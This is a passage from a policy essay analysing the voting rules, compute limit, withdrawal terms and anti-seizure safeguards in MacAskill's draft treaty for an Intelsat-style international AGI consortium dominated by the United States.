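| Release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Run and adapt that model | Yes |
| Transfer intellectual property to companies | Sell the consortium's technology, if they are the chosen companies | Yes |

The compute limit is the important omission. Forethought expects the limit to vary as algorithms improve, and leaves changes "up to Intelsat for AGI". If that means an ordinary vote, the United States could raise the limit with its 52 percent of the vote. If it chose 10^30, developers could use a thousand times as much computation without permission. The treaty would still contain a monopoly, but that monopoly might not cover any training run a company could afford.

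The other members could answer that the limit is a number in the treaty, so changing it is an amendment, but this is hard to reconcile with leaving the limit up to the organisation. A better argument is that the list of major decisions begins with "include" and so may be incomplete. However, the draft doesn't say who decides whether an unlisted decision is major, and the United States could claim that a simple majority is enough to settle that question too.

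Approving individual training runs is a narrower option. The developer would have to accept oversight to verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. However, the United States could approve American companies' runs and refuse everyone else's. That might be worse for the other members than either keeping the full monopoly or ending it entirely, since their own companies would still face the ban.

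The United States could also use the same 52 percent of the vote to tighten the monopoly by lowering the limit, which might become necessary as algorithms improve. MacAskill considers a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A run of 10^27 operations would then achieve what had taken 10^32, and the limit would have to fall to 10^22 to bar the same models. The United States could therefore let exclusivity erode by declining to lower the limit.

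Releasing weights would loosen the monopoly less than it seems to, because outsiders could use the finished model but would still need permission to train a larger one. It would also be the hardest step to reverse.

Enforcement is also on the list of major decisions, so a large member could break the exclusivity rule and block any action against itself. If an American company trained a model in secret, the other members would need two-thirds of the votes to act, and the United States could stop them because no clause makes an accused member abstain.

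It also isn't entirely clear how complete the monopoly would be. In MacAskill's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. In his fuller table, they stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", and the treaty text allows any run that the consortium approves.

### Two-thirds of what?

The note's main text and appendix also set different rules for major decisions. The main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The appendix, which is the treaty itself, requires only two-thirds of the votes.

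With nine founders, the rule in the main text means six. The United States would need five others however many votes it had, and any four founders could block. Under the appendix, the United States might need nobody, depending on which shares count towards the total:

| Shares that count as votes | Total | US share | Further points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 100 | 52% | 14.67 |
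| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' points only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| All, after countries buy half of the 23 and companies half | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| The founders' points and all 23, bought by countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |

The draft doesn't define the total. Suppose that the 10 points for countries in good standing count, but unsold shares and shares held by companies do not. If other countries have bought *x* of the 23 points, the United States needs this many more:

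⅔ × (77 + *x*) − 52 = (2*x* − 2) ÷ 3

The answer is zero when *x* is 1, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. So the United States could amend the treaty alone until other countries had bought more than one point. If the 10 points didn't count either, it could amend the treaty alone until those countries had bought more than 11.

The United States might also control how fast that happened. The consortium would sell the 23 points in stages, and the list of major decisions includes neither the timing nor the choice between willing buyers. The list does include refusing membership to a willing country, but the consortium could sell the first stages to companies without refusing any country membership. American companies could buy most of the shares and keep the total close to 77 without casting a vote.

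Selling slowly would cost the United States money, though. Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and the 10 points for countries in good standing appear to be free, so the other holders would have to cover those countries' share of the cost. If the consortium sold all 23 points, the United States would pay 52/90 of the bill, or 58 percent. If it sold none and the founders made up the difference, the United States would pay 52/67, or 78 percent. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the United States would pay about $200 billion more if no shares were sold, so Congress might well prefer that the consortium sell them.

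If all 100 points count, the nine founders hold 67, a third of a point more than they need to pass an amendment. Even if everyone else bought every available share, their 33 points would not be enough to block one. A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post complained that the Five Eyes had 67 percent and could rule everyone else permanently. That figure is for all nine founders, and the Five Eyes would have 59.5 with an equal split, but the complaint is right about countries outside the founding group.

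The votes attached to unsold shares could also count in the total, although nobody can cast them. They would then have the same effect as votes against every major decision. The eight smaller founders could together block such a decision, because the remaining votes would come to only 62.

Intelsat's 1964 rule avoided this problem by requiring the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, whatever the total. The same clause here would require 64.5 points, just under two-thirds of 100, and the United States could never satisfy the clause alone.

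The United States keeps its veto under all of these readings. It has 52 points out of a total that can't exceed 100, so it always has more than half of the votes, and it needs only a little over a third to block.

### The promise of definitive arrangements

The treaty is explicitly interim, and members are to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for waiting because, if the first AGI made the consortium powerful enough to act as a world government, its founders would be designing something nobody knows how to design, and they would do it better later with AI's help.

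AGI's arrival affects the deadline only if it comes before 2040. The draft defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee decides when somebody has met this definition. The draft doesn't specify who appoints the committee. If that is an ordinary decision, the United States could appoint the people who determine when the countdown to the deadline begins.

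Intelsat's founders also postponed the hard questions, but they specified more of the procedure for settling them. Under the 1964 text in the UK Treaty Series, the governing committee had to report on the options for definitive arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The definitive arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments, and give all parties a chance to help determine policy. MacAskill's draft sets a date but names no negotiator, requires no conference, and sets no majority for approving the result. It also doesn't specify whether definitive arrangements should end the monopoly or make it permanent under new rules.

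The draft treaty also has no default if 2045 arrives without agreement. Some members could argue that the interim treaty continues, as Intelsat's did under an express clause, while others could argue that it has expired because it was described as interim and had a final date. The first reading seems stronger to me on the wording, since a missed promise to negotiate doesn't normally end a treaty.

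The United States could exploit either reading by rejecting every replacement treaty. It would keep its 52 percent of the vote if the existing treaty continued, and it would force an end to the monopoly if the treaty lapsed.

Five years after AGI may also be too late for a real negotiation. Everyone at Intelsat's founding expected the American lead to shrink. Hadshar warns that if the American lead in AI grew instead, the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. In MacAskill's faster scenario, the economy doubles every year, which would make it 32 times larger by the five-year deadline. The other members would have little to bargain with if most of that growth had happened under American control.

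### Leaving and withholding money

The draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give a year's notice. Intelsat's interim agreement let a member leave on three months' notice, after paying what it owed and a sum for contracts already signed. The remaining members then took over its share.

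If the United States left this consortium on Intelsat's terms, the eight other founders' share would rise from 15 percent to 31 percent, and so would their part of the bills. They would own a project that had lost half its data centres. The United States would lose its claim on the consortium's models, which belong to the organisation, but the engineers who built them might well work for American companies.

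Recent withdrawals make an American exit easy to imagine. On 28 September 2026 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, which only Russia and Belarus had left before. According to Gulf News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away from global groups*, the State Department mentioned the annual contribution and said it saw no tangible benefit to national security. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reports that a presidential memorandum in January ordered steps to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them linked to the United Nations. The American exit from the World Health Organization was due to take effect in January too, a year after the order to leave, and the exit from UNESCO is due at the end of December.

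This is good evidence that an American government will leave organisations its predecessors valued, but weaker evidence that it would leave this one. The United States had no veto over most of what those bodies did, and none of them owned anything like a frontier model. It has stayed in the IMF and the World Bank, where it has vetoes. A member with 52 percent of the votes has less reason to leave than one that others can outvote.

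The United States might not need to leave the treaty at all, because as a member it could license developers at home and then block any vote to enforce the treaty. If it left, the others could vote without it to declare it out of good standing and cut it off from AI-related trade. The draft therefore gives the United States a reason to remain a member while breaking the rules.

Withholding money is also less useful to a member with enough votes to set the budget by simple majority. It becomes a threat when the American administration supports the project but Congress doesn't fund it. The United States has stopped large payments before. In 2018 it ended its contributions to the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, after supplying about 30 percent of the agency's funding. If the consortium ran out of money while the ban remained, nobody could lawfully develop frontier AI, which would amount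 to an unplanned pause.

Under Intelsat's rules, the committee could treat a member that stayed in default as having withdrawn, and a member's share shrank if it declined to fund an expansion that others paid for. The draft treaty has neither rule, so a founder might stop paying and keep its votes.

### Holding the data centres

Half of the consortium's computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI, and he proposes two safeguards.

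One safeguard against the host seizing the project is a set of shutdown controls that the leaders of every founding country could use. If any founder could shut everything down alone, New Zealand would have a stronger veto over the project's work than the United States has over its rules. Any of the nine governments could also trigger a shutdown by mistake, have its control hacked, or threaten a shutdown to win some other dispute. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce those risks, but it would also slow the response to a seizure. Under either rule, the host could send engineers to disconnect the controls before announcing anything.

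In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept these controls. He offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other founders owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States could replace the loss in about nine months at the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers. It would need longer if the allies also stopped supplying chipmaking equipment.

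The second safeguard is to encrypt the model weights so that two-thirds of the founders must cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders and a requirement of six, the key would be the constant term of a random polynomial of degree five, and each founder would hold one point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the polynomial and therefore the key, but five would learn nothing about the key from theirs.

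This would stop the United States from unlocking a stored copy by itself. But each founder counts equally in the scheme, regardless of its share of the votes, so any six of the other eight could unlock the weights without the United States. If those eight had equal shares, the six would have 11.25 percent of the votes. Releasing a model over an American veto would break the treaty, but the encryption wouldn't prevent it.

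Split keys also protect a model least while it is running, because computers normally have to decrypt weights to run them. Whoever controlled the building might then be able to copy the weights, unless the hardware was secure against its operator. Split keys would not stop a country with enough chips and the right engineers from training another model.

So both safeguards could delay a seizure or make it less worthwhile, which may be quite valuable if the danger passes quickly. Neither would help members end exclusivity against American wishes, except as something they could threaten to use.

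The allies might have a better threat in their control of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers cannot currently replace. But the United States could keep using the chips it already had, and Hadshar notes that it might stop depending on its allies once it had enough chips to develop AGI, so the threat would weaken just as the project succeeded. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, would have no founder's vote and no part of the key.

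### The case for American dominance

MacAskill defends the 52 percent as necessary for having an international project at all. The United States already leads in AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without partners, through private companies or a project with the government. A treaty that gave allies a say over the AI's basic aims and the release of its weights would be a large gain over that, even if they could never outvote the United States. He accepts that the plan is unjust to most of the world's population.

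MacAskill also gives the United States reasons to accept partners. Their membership would spread the cost, bring in talent and secure the flow of chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment or build a rival project. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but governments might behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that whoever got it first could leave them powerless.

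I find... 

the argument convincing as a defence of American control over daily business, and probably of an American veto over releasing dangerous models. It does much less to justify letting the United States open the monopoly alone. One of MacAskill's own aims is that no single country should control superintelligence, and American negotiators who already had a majority and a veto would lose little if the compute limit and outside approvals joined the list of major decisions.

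The comparison with an American project also leaves out what the allies would give up. Without the treaty they would have no vote, but they would be free to build frontier AI themselves, as Abecassis and colleagues want the bridge powers to do. Under the treaty, eight countries would surrender that freedom for 15 percent of the equity, whereas Intelsat's other founders began with 39 percent. If the allies could never catch up, they would be giving up very little. But MacAskill thinks they could build their own systems with more time. If so, accepting an American veto over ending the monopoly would be a great sacrifice.

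He has also become less sure that the project is desirable. Since first writing the note, he has come to think it more likely that AI progress will accelerate more mildly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. Either possibility would weaken the case for starting a monopoly and give members of an existing one a reason to vote to end it early.
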